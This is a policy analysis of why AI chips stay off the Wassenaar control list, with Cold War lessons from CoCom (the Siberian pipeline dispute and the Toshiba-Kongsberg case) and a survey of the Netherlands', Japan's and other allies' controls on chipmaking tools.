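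The US decision to act first fully explains why AI chips were not on the list in October 2022. It explains their absence since then less well, because a government can control an item at home and still propose it to the regime. Acting first did make a Wassenaar entry less urgent, because the FDPR already gave BIS jurisdiction over any AI chip from TSMC. An entry would have brought help with enforcement but added little to that jurisdiction.

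### Russia's veto

There is good evidence that Russia has blocked additions to the control list. SIPRI says a Russian veto prevented agreement on several of them. The European Commission (2025) said Russia's behavior since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made it difficult to reach agreement. No official list of the blocked items exists, so it is only an inference that AI chips were among them.

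A veto in Vienna also did more damage in Brussels than in Washington. As the Semiconductor Industry Association explained in 2022, the EU had no authority to make its members control items outside the regimes' lists. A single European government could add items nationally, on grounds of public security, but on semiconductors none had done so. BIS has never needed the regime's permission, so Russia could hold up the Europeans and leave the Americans unaffected. (In 2025 the EU found a way around this.)

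But Russia has not blocked every new control, so CSIS's *Wa Wa Wassenaar* goes too far in calling consensus "virtually impossible" with Russia as a member. In December 2022, nine months after the invasion, the members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion, according to NTI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on suborbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. The members also clarified an entry on semiconductor substrates, the coated wafers on which some chips are built.

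The results for 2025 were less substantial. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updates to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. It mentions no new controls. The next plenary was due in December 2026 under a South Korean chair, and no outcome was public in the first days of that month.

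The regime's record before the invasion of Ukraine strengthens the case against Russia. In December 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed to control software for designing EUV masks, the templates that carry a chip's pattern. In December 2021 they agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced fabs were about to adopt. Members could evidently agree on controls for cutting-edge chipmaking technology while Russia was cooperating. The regime's public record since February 2022 shows no comparable controls on chips.

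A weakness of this comparison is that two things changed in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine, and eight months later the United States turned chip controls into an openly anti-China policy. A government that accepted controls on obscure design software in 2021 might have opposed the same proposal in 2023 because such controls had become associated with that policy. Russia depends heavily on trade with China, so it could have objected for this reason as well as because of its dispute with the West. Political vetoes also predate the war. *Revising Export Control Lists* notes that several states have at some point blocked all of a year's changes to make a larger point.

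### A list for weapons

Six weeks before the invasion, the Semiconductor Industry Association had already offered a different explanation. It argued that even if the chip-producing allies agreed on controls aimed at a particular country, most other members would refuse, mainly because the regime's mandate covers only items with a material connection to weapons. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the existing regimes are "too narrowly scoped" to deal with China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology. It also considered the regimes' neutrality between countries a limit.

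The founding text gives this argument some support. The Arrangement's purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive technology. It "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and is not supposed to impede genuine civilian trade. A dual-use item belongs on the list if it is a major or key element for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members also consider whether non-members sell the item. That counts against listing AI chips, because Taiwan makes most of the best ones and China makes some of its own, and neither is a member.

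But an AI-chip threshold would not break any of these rules. A limit of 4,800 does not name China and would apply equally to a sale to Brazil. Militaries use AI chips, and the founding text provides for cooperation against military buyers when the behavior of a state becomes "a cause for serious concern". EU governments evidently thought that powerful chips fitted the arrangement's purpose, since the Commission says they accepted their 2025 commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Members also agreed to control chip-design software, which is less directly linked to a weapon than the chip inside the weapon is.

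The mandate is a much bigger obstacle to what Washington wanted to do after listing the chips, which was to hold back China's AI capability in general, including that of civilian companies. Members of a regime that promises to leave civilian trade alone can require a license for sales to those companies, but the regime gives them no reason to refuse one when the buyer is an online retailer. So the mandate probably would not have kept AI chips off the list, but it would have made listing them much less useful to the United States.

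### Slow procedure and lost sales

CSIS and others also blame Wassenaar's annual cycle, and they are right about chips. BIS revised its thresholds to cover NVIDIA's H800 in a year, and Wassenaar could not have acted that fast. A proposal filed in March 2023 would have reached the plenary on November 30, 2023 (date from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023) and European law in late 2024, when NVIDIA had already moved on to another generation of chips.

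However, a slow process can only explain a delay. Members met in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and even a three-year process that began in March 2023 would have finished by spring 2026. Some other obstacle must have kept AI chips off the list.

Commercial interest is one likely reason. When China began Project 909 in the 1990s to build its own chip industry, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it chipmaking tools while American regulators were still discussing whether to license American ones. CSIS takes this example from William Reinsch, one of its trade specialists, who has also testified that governments find it hard to agree on controls beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. Any member with a toolmaker has a reason to delay controls, and the regime cannot force it to act sooner.

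Commercial interest explains much more about tools than about finished AI chips. Apart from the United States, hardly any member sells leading AI processors. South Korea sells the memory that goes with them, but most of the others would have lost almost no revenue by agreeing to a threshold. They worried about the rest of their trade. CSIS found European governments cautious about controls that explicitly targeted China, because Beijing might see them as a provocation and European trade and investment could suffer. That is a reason to prefer a control list entry that names no country to an American-style ban, and the EU eventually adopted such an entry. Commercial interest may have slowed a deal on AI chips, but it probably did not prevent one.

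### If Russia left

Russia's veto is therefore the most likely reason that AI chips were still not on the list in 2025. Some officials have looked for a way to continue without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". The United States and the EU discussed it in January 2024 but reached no conclusion.

Wassenaar's founding text has rules for admitting members but none for removing them. Expelling Russia would require the agreement of every member, including Russia. Russia is also unlikely to leave voluntarily. According to CSIS, membership gives it international status, lets it ensure that the regime does not turn against it, and allows it to veto proposals that would hurt its economic or security interests. Trying to force Russia out might drive out other members too, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" framework.

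If Russia did leave, 41 governments would still have to agree, including India and Turkey, which have often not followed Western policy on Russia and China. It is unclear how those two would vote on AI chips. The Europeans would be easier to persuade because they have already adopted their own threshold. An entry for AI chips would probably pass within a few years, perhaps with a threshold closer to the European one. An entry for immersion DUV scanners would be harder to pass because a lot of money is at stake.

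The other limits would remain. Each government would still decide its own licenses, the founding text would protect civilian trade, and a new threshold would take one to three years to become law in Europe. Member governments would control the same chips, but Washington would have no assurance that any of them would refuse a sale to China.

### What the regime is still good for

In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who runs the Wassenaar secretariat, calls the lists "a global standard" and "a public good" and reports regular talks with 45 countries outside the regime. Promoting the regime is part of his job, but the claim that non-members copy the list is well supported. Taiwan bases its dual-use list on the EU's, which incorporates Wassenaar's, and by 2022 Taiwan controlled every item in the electronics category. Singapore and Israel also follow the Wassenaar list closely.

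If Wassenaar members had agreed on a threshold for AI chips, Taiwan would probably have adopted it routinely within a year or two, despite not being a member. Its own customs officers would then have enforced it at the port where most of the chips leave. Instead, Taiwan was still working to align with the FDPR in 2026.

Shared definitions also save work. A company that sells from four countries can classify a product once, and a licensing officer in Warsaw can tell what a colleague in Tokyo has refused. The American control list incorporates the regime's entries. Many governments have tied their domestic laws to the regime's list, so dissolving the regime could leave them without a legal basis for controls that nobody disputes. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle export control instruments, despite the strain on them, and took this as a sign that many states still value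 them.

Governments have begun to converge on a definition for AI chips outside the Wassenaar regime, though. In November 2026 the EU extended its controls to data-center chips with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. BIS had used the same measures and thresholds in its October 2023 rules.

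## Did consensus or pressure hold allies together in the Cold War?

CoCom, the Western committee that Wassenaar replaced, let each member block another member's sales, which no Wassenaar government can do. Its members also agreed on an adversary, and Russia, which now belongs to Wassenaar, had no seat. Advocates of joint chip controls often look back to CoCom, which operated for 44 years. Its members argued about the embargo for most of that time, and in 1982 Washington bypassed the committee and tried to control European factories with a rule very like today's FDPR.

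### A committee without a treaty

Britain and France began negotiating a common embargo list with other European governments in 1949. American officials were happy for them to lead and, according to Casey, thought the other Europeans would be more likely to join if the British asked them. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had 17: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

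In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom's members had ever put their agreement in writing. They had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow rules they adopted unanimously, and each wrote the rules into its own law. Washington revealed CoCom's existence in 1953, but the members never published its lists. In *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (1984), Kempe and Lachica found that its Paris headquarters still had no plaque and no entry in the phone book. Secrecy made it easier for some governments to take part. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

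The committee kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use products such as computers and jet engines. If a company wanted to sell an embargoed item on this list to a communist country, its government had to ask the committee for an exception. Delegates considered the requests every week, and a single objection was enough to stop a sale.

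| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At most 17, all aligned with the United States | 42, including Russia |
| Target | The Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | No named country |
| Changes to the control list | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Sales of listed goods | Any member could block another's sale of the most sensitive goods | Each government decides for itself |
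| Control lists | Secret | Published |
| Legal basis | No treaty; members used national law | No treaty; members use national law |

CoCom required every member to agree before anyone could sell a listed item, so one objection kept the embargo in place. The Wassenaar Arrangement also requires unanimity, but for adding a new product to its list, so one objection can leave companies free to sell that product.

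The members rarely used this power. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, though companies probably didn't bother to apply for sales they expected the committee to refuse. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases, but it also made 419 requests of its own that year. A government whose request was rejected could still invoke its national interest and go ahead, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years.

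American money helps explain why the Europeans joined. Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in American aid in 1949, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or officials had simply avoided a confrontation.

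By one estimate, compiled from national lists and private interviews, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. Aid and the fear of war both declined after Korea, so these numbers cannot show which of them had kept the list long. But the list still had 149 items in 1976, long after aid had stopped giving Washington much leverage. West German, French and Japanese officials said they would restrict military exports to communist countries even without CoCom. They disagreed with Washington mainly about civilian goods.

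### The Siberian gas pipeline

The United States had already lost one dispute over a pipeline. In November 1962 it tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It expected Britain to refuse in CoCom, so it obtained a NATO resolution instead. West Germany complied and barred three steel companies from fulfilling contracts worth $28 million, which nearly brought down its governing coalition. Britain treated the resolution as nonbinding, Italy honored its existing contracts, and Japan and Sweden, which were outside NATO, kept selling. A newspaper account in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) reports that the Soviet Union made none of this pipe in 1961 but 600,000 tons a year by 1965. The oil pipeline was finished about a year late.

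The 1982 dispute was about a much larger project to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* put its planned capacity at 35 billion cubic meters a year, with West Germany, France, Italy and Austria among the buyers. European companies had contracts to supply the turbines and compressors to move the gas, and several of them used technology licensed from General Electric.

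In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and banned American companies from selling it oil and gas equipment. The ban stopped General Electric from sending $175 million worth of turbine rotors to its European licensees and Caterpillar from delivering 200 pipelaying machines. But a French licensee, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors itself, so the ban on its own could not stop the Soviet gas pipeline.

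On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licenses. Administration officials hoped to delay the pipeline by one to three years. The regulation applied to foreign goods derived from American technical data and to goods made in plants based on such data, much as the FDPR does now. It could apply even if the data had left the United States years earlier, as long as an American company still received royalties for them. The administration was therefore telling several European companies to break contracts that had been legal when they signed them.

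The European Community (1982) protested on August 12 that the regulation was unlawful. It argued mainly that a state may regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals, and that goods and technology "do not have any nationality". It also pointed out that American law discouraged American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. The United States had based the extension on foreign policy, not national security, which made it harder to claim that European turbines threatened American safety.

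Britain had already done more than protest. On August 2 its trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to comply, using a 1980 law against foreign interference in British trade. Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, shows how much jobs mattered. One speaker said about 3,000 were at stake, and another said unemployment was close to 20% in Clydebank, where the turbine maker John Brown operated. Cockfield also complained that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union large quantities of grain while expecting its allies to give up their pipeline contracts.

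France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The company delayed for three days while diplomats looked for a way out, according to Papers Past's *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, and then a freighter left Le Havre with three of them. The US Commerce Department asked for an order against Dresser France two hours later. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, lists the penalties that followed:

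| Date of US order | Company | What it had helped to ship |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Dresser France and Creusot-Loire (France) | Three compressors |
| September 4 | Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Two turbines |
| September 9 | John Brown (Britain) | Six turbines |
| October 5 | AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann (West Germany) | Two turbines |

The first order cut Dresser France off from all American exports. Twelve days later the Commerce Department narrowed the order to oil and gas. Dresser argued in an American court that its French employees faced criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French government. The American government replied that the company had encouraged the French order. The court refused to suspend the American penalties, but the deliveries had already taken place. Given contradictory orders, the European companies had obeyed the governments of the countries where their factories were.

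Reagan lifted both the June extension and the original ban on November 13. He announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, strengthen controls on strategic goods, and work toward common rules on credit, according to the Reagan Library (1982). France said it was not a party to the agreement. The allies' promises did not cover the existing pipeline contracts, and reporters asked Reagan whether he had caved in.

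Reagan had a motive to present the deal as a success, but he said much the same in private. In a *Diary Entry* (1982) four days earlier, he called it "more effective than our pipe line sanctions". In the *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), he predicted that joint policies would affect Soviet behavior more than the unilateral measure had. The sanctions may have helped produce the agreement, since Reagan had asked the same governments for a common policy in July 1981 and got nowhere. If so, Washington secured some fairly vague promises through sanctions that caused a serious quarrel in the alliance.

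American companies also suffered. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the business. Some of the loss came from slow licensing under earlier controls. General Electric recovered its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees then looked for other suppliers or decided to make the parts themselves.

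The same allies had recently accepted a stricter embargo inside CoCom. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded them to allow no exceptions for Soviet purchases of goods under the general embargo, according to the National Academies. Every member had approved the list of those goods, whereas the United States alone decided to control much of the pipeline equipment.

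### Toshiba and Kongsberg

An agreed list did not guarantee that companies would obey it. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trading organization with links to the KGB bought milling machines for submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8% owned by Toshiba, supplied four of them under a $17.4 million deal in April 1981. Each could shape a propeller 30 feet across and move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software. In 1983, Toshiba Machine sold the same buyer four smaller machines for $10.7 million.

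CoCom prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for less capable machines. Both ministries accepted these false descriptions and approved the exports without asking CoCom for an exception, so the other members had no chance to use their veto, a power that Wassenaar does not give its members.

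The sales came to light in early 1987. By one account, an employee of the small Japanese company that had introduced the buyer tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sales. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba found that top executives at Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorized the sales.

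In the summer of 1987 the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products from the American market for two to five years. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, flew to Washington for three days of emergency talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987) reports that he promised heavier criminal penalties, more time to prosecute, better inspections and an increase in export control staff from 40 to 80. The Japanese government also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost the company more than $100 million, and gave the export broker C. Itoh a three-month ban on machine tools. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences.

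Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged three Kongsberg officials and passed a new export control law in December 1987. Its police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, all with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of the machines had gone to military plants. All the countries involved except West Germany ignored Norway's requests for help with the investigation. The police also found that officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents.

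Evidently, CoCom's members had left a large gap in their embargo for a decade, and some had little wish to find it. American pressure did more to close the gap than the committee had. Japan made its promises while Congress was considering a ban, and by April 1988 it had strengthened its export law and doubled the number of investigators.

Congress imposed penalties anyway. In the spring of 1988, House and Senate negotiators agreed to ban imports from Toshiba Machine and government purchases from its parent for three years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports. The bans became law that August, with similar measures against Kongsberg. The Japanese government called the sanctions deplorable because it had already punished the company and considered enforcement its own responsibility. The timing partly supports its complaint, since the reforms came before the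 penalties and were probably prompted by the threat of them. The British, French and West German firms that the Norwegian police had named received no comparable punishment.

### Why pressure worked once and failed once

Washington put heavy pressure on its allies in both cases. In 1982 it demanded that Europeans obey a rule they had rejected, while in 1987 it demanded that Japan and Norway enforce one they had accepted. A Japanese minister could call the Toshiba sale a crime against Japan's security, but no British minister could say the same about John Brown selling a turbine from Clydebank, because British law allowed the sale.

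The two cases also differed in other ways. Toshiba sold televisions and computers to American consumers, so Congress could threaten a market that mattered far more to the company than its Soviet business. The threat also targeted only two companies in two countries, so a united response was less likely than in 1982, when Washington antagonized most of Western Europe at once. And Soviet submarines worried Japan and Norway directly, because both have long coastlines near Soviet naval bases. With so many differences, the two cases cannot prove that the prior agreement was decisive.

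Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary goods of military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken its whole economy. As Casey summarizes this history, the Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb briefly won European support for a very broad embargo. By the mid-1950s the Europeans were pressing for a narrower one, which CoCom enforced for most of the next forty years, though American officials often wanted it to be broader.

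Mastanduno also explains why an informal committee was useful. The main reason for cheating was the fear that a neighbor would quietly take the business. The committee played a modest role, but it eased that fear by letting each government see what the others were refusing to sell.

Mastanduno argues that the embargo also depended on American leadership, which meant keeping the list militarily justifiable and following the rules at home. The United States often did this badly. CoCom's procedures called for a decision on each exception request within 18 days, and the United States had the worst record of meeting that deadline, though it submitted the most requests. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. A French company got the contract, and Carter reversed the policy the following April. Europeans could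 reasonably wonder whether the United States made such refusals for security, political or commercial reasons.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines more generally when other countries join a sanctions campaign. She combined statistics on sanctions since 1945 with case studies, and found more cooperation when the leading country accepted substantial costs itself and when an international institution supported the sanctions. Accepting costs shows that the leader is serious. Working through an institution ties the dispute to other benefits that members value, so members that refuse to cooperate risk losing those benefits.

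The pipeline dispute fits both findings, because Washington exempted its grain farmers and bypassed the committee in which its allies had a vote. But an institution's endorsement may partly result from its members' agreement rather than cause it, since institutions are most likely to endorse sanctions their members already favor. CoCom's members were able to tighten controls because of the fear that followed Korea and Afghanistan, but without a standing committee they would have had to negotiate each response from scratch.

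The evidence on side payments (benefits offered in exchange for cooperation) is weaker. Aid was probably important in CoCom's first years, although nobody has a clean way to separate its effect from that of fear of the Soviet Union. In 1988 Congress promised nearly license-free American exports to CoCom members and cooperating countries whose controls met certain standards, but three years later the executive branch had not certified a single country, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

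### From the Soviet bloc to China

The allies now have much more trade at risk than they did in the Cold War. Western Europe traded relatively little with the Soviet bloc when it joined CoCom, and communist countries still accounted for only a small share of Japan's trade in the 1970s. China is Japan's largest trading partner and one of the European Union's largest. It can therefore punish an allied government in many industries unrelated to chips, which the Soviet Union could rarely do.

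Today's allies also agree less about the danger than Cold War allies did. Mastanduno concluded in 1992 that without a direct military threat there was "little to sustain Western Europe's interest" in the embargo, and CoCom closed two years later. Japan and Taiwan may see China as a direct military threat, but China is much farther from the Netherlands than the Red Army was in 1950.

CoCom's treatment of China is a discouraging precedent. During the Korean War its members set up a special committee that restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. They dropped the stricter rules in 1957. By the late 1970s Britain wanted to sell Harrier fighter jets to China and discussed the sale directly with other governments instead of submitting it to CoCom. The allies could not keep a tougher policy on China for even a decade when trade was small, and they will find it harder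 to keep one now.

American leverage over companies is greater now than it was in 1982. The 1982 penalties cut a few European firms off from American oil and gas technology, but another European firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could already make the critical part. A leading-edge chipmaker cannot replace its American machines in the same way, so the lesson that companies obey the government where their factories are may not hold for TSMC. Allied governments are more likely than TSMC to resist American pressure, because they don't buy chipmaking tools and have voters to answer to.

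Some allied officials may welcome the pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the CoCom list gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse if China or the Soviet Union asked for sensitive goods. Casey quotes Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official at the Commerce Department, who says the FDPR now does something similar for allies that share American concerns but lack the legal authority or political will to act. Wolf adds that other allies resent it, though they are usually too polite to say so. Such cover was easier to provide when the lists were secret, because a public American demand leaves an ally less room to claim that its policy is its own.

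The Cold War record suggests that allies will accept narrow controls on goods with a clear military use, and will enforce them better if Washington catches them being careless. It gives much less reason to expect them to accept an embargo meant to slow China's civilian AI industry, which is closer to what Mastanduno calls economic warfare. The deadline that Congress was considering in December 2026 falls between the Toshiba and pipeline cases, since the governments concerned already control some chipmaking tools but have not agreed to match the whole American list.

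## What have allied governments adopted, and where do they stop?

The Dutch government was limiting China's access to chipmaking tools before the October 2022 US rules. In 2019 American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of selling EUV machines to China, and the Netherlands agreed to restrict the sales. The Dutch defense ministry concluded in an October 2020 memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentions an "emphatic appeal" from Washington, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), the CSIS survey of allied export law. It is hard to tell whether the security concern or the American request counted for more.

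EUV was the easy case because it had a single supplier and an existing Wassenaar entry. The October 2022 rules covered many other tools, including several that Dutch and Japanese companies also made and that no regime controlled.

### The understanding of January 2023

After October 2022, American companies needed licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security to sell advanced tools to China or service machines in advanced fabs there, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors mostly did not.

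In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to close part of this gap. They never published the terms, so outsiders have had to infer them from what each government did next. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced fabs in China, include anything like the Entity List, or control what Chinese companies buy to build their own chipmaking tools. He correctly predicted that Dutch and Japanese companies would go on selling products and services that their American competitors could not.

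The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the plan in a letter to parliament in March that did not mention China. The controls would cover "very specific technologies" in which the Netherlands had a leading position, including the most advanced immersion DUV scanners, and she promised to consider each license application individually (DutchNews.nl, 2023). Japan announced controls on 23 types of tool the same month. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Tokyo did not have "one particular country in mind".

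Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government published its regulation on June 30 and applied it from September 1, according to Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The regulation covers machines, software specially designed for them, and the technology needed to develop, make or use them. Baker McKenzie notes that the Dutch gave these items codes styled after those on the EU's control list, although the EU did not yet control the items. Press reports suggested the Dutch hoped the EU would adopt the entries later.

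The Dutch controls restricted ASML's best immersion machines. In January 2024, its executives said they expected no licenses that year to sell the NXT:2000 series and above to China, which would cost the company 10% to 15% of its equipment sales there, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

### What they added later

| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 2024 | National controls on chipmaking items, including tools for wafer inspection and dry etching |
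| South Korea | August 2024 | Legal power to control items agreed outside the four traditional regimes |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Two older ASML immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i |
| Japan | September 2024 | Scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors |
| Netherlands | October 2024 | Items for quantum technology, semiconductors and 3D printing |
| Netherlands | April 2025 | Some measuring and inspection tools, and software for optimizing production |
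| Japan | April 2025 | More than a dozen semiconductor-related items |
| Taiwan | June 2025 | Huawei and SMIC added to its own entity list |

Most of these steps were small. The Government of the Netherlands wrote in *Klever* (2025) that its April 2025 extension covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". Several steps followed American pressure fairly closely. In October 2024, leaders of a House committee wrote to Japan's ambassador asking for urgent action on tool sales, and in January 2025 Japan announced it would add 21 items to its list. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany had added its items in July 2024 to align with the United States.

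South Korea has been more cautious. About 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, and Samsung and SK Hynix had recently spent more than $20 billion on fabs there. By March 2025, the government had not controlled any advanced chip technology beyond the regimes' lists.

Taiwan started from a stricter position because it already required licenses for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China. Allies' controls usually name no country, so Taiwan is a partial exception. Three months before Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, Allen and Goldston had found that no ally had publicly put such controls on Chinese AI or chip companies.

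### The powers that allies have

The table shows each government's legal powers as of March 2025, based on Allen and Goldston's country surveys. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| | Control lists beyond the regimes | End-user list | End-use controls | Servicing and staff | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, and can single out China | Entity List | WMD, military, supercomputers, advanced chips | License needed to support advanced chip production in China | FDPR and de minimis rule |
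| EU | No, but members may act alone | None, except through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses | None |
| Netherlands | Yes, on grounds of public security | None | As EU | As EU | None |
| Germany | Yes, on security or foreign policy grounds | None | As EU | As EU | None |
| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | WMD and some military buyers | WMD and some military uses | WMD only | None |
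| South Korea | Yes, since August 2024 | Based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD only; a separate law protects key technologies | None |
| Taiwan | Yes, including tools for China | Yes | WMD | None in export law; other laws restrict engineers and investment | None |

For control lists, the evidence strongly supports Allen and Goldston's finding that a lack of authority alone does not explain the gap. Japan used a law that was more than 70 years old, and the Dutch went from announcement to regulation in under four months.

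The German case is a good test because the law stayed the same while the policy changed. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, from shipping components for advanced chip production to China. The German government was reluctant. Four months later it used its existing powers to list etching and inspection tools. South Korea is the reverse case because it gained a new power but did not use it for at least seven months. This is weaker evidence than the German case, since seven months is not long for a ministry to draft a new control.

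The law looks like a bigger obstacle to controlling servicing and staff, because allied governments can generally control services only if they contribute to WMD or certain military uses. But US authority had much the same limit until October 2022, when BIS got around it by deciding that supporting advanced chip production in China "could involve" support for WMD. An allied government could adopt the same interpretation, although its courts might not accept it.

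The Dutch government can also restrict some servicing through its 2023 regulation, which covers software and technology for using the listed machines. Much of a service engineer's work depends on both. In 2024 the government reportedly declined to renew ASML's license to service machines in China and supply spare parts. ASML still services machines there, so any refusal must have been only partial. But if ASML needed a license at all, the government already had some control over servicing.

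The lack of an end-user list is a more serious legal limit in Europe. To restrict all sales to a company such as SMIC, the EU would have to use sanctions, which need unanimous approval from member governments. The Dutch can consider the buyer when ASML applies to sell a listed machine, but they cannot easily stop the sale of an unlisted one. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the Netherlands and Japan apply some restrictions to particular buyers of ASML and Tokyo Electron tools. Allen and Goldston found no public ones. Both accounts could be correct if the two governments restrict buyers through individual license decisions.

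Allied governments' lack of legal authority matters most when production takes place abroad. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the FDPR. Toolmakers would find it harder than chemical companies to move a factory, but the same legal gap exists.

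Enforcement is a separate problem. Taiwan requires engineers who work on key technologies to get approval before they travel to China. In 2024 a Taiwanese research institute found that the Chinese company Bitmain had avoided this requirement by hiring engineers to work remotely from Taiwan.

Chinese threats also affect what governments are willing to do. As the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador there warned that China "won't just swallow this" but did not say what it would do.

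### Thirty-three exempt countries

When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries from most of the new license requirements. The list, in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Australia and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea and Taiwan are not on it.

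Companies that ship from other countries face stricter terms:

| Where the tool is shipped from | The most advanced tools, to any buyer in China | Other tools, to Chinese plants listed under footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 countries (unless the seller is Chinese-owned) | No US license | No US license |
| South Korea | License, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | License for tools in class 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
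| Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore | License, unless that country has equivalent controls | License for most tools, or only for class 3B993 if the seller is based in one of the 33 |

Class 3B993 includes ASML's less precise immersion scanners.

BIS explained that the 33 exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the most important tools. These cannot be the only criteria, because South Korea, which was not exempted, also belongs to the regimes and had just given itself wider authority. According to Allen and Goldston, American officials judged that South Korea lacked "equivalent controls". But the 33 exempt countries probably did not all have them either. Allen and Goldston name only five EU members that had recently adopted national controls, while the exemption list includes 25. BIS may have excused the others because most make few tools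 that China needs.

The exemption rewards governments by letting them make the licensing decisions. The Netherlands had already taken over such decisions for two ASML scanners, the 1970i and 1980i. Until September 2024, ASML needed Washington's permission to sell them, because the United States controlled them and the Netherlands did not. The Dutch government then added both to its own list, and ASML could apply in The Hague instead. TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* reports that ASML called this a "technical change" that would not affect its financial outlook. Reinette Klever, the minister who made the decision, said she did so for security reasons, but it also gave her government control over these sales.

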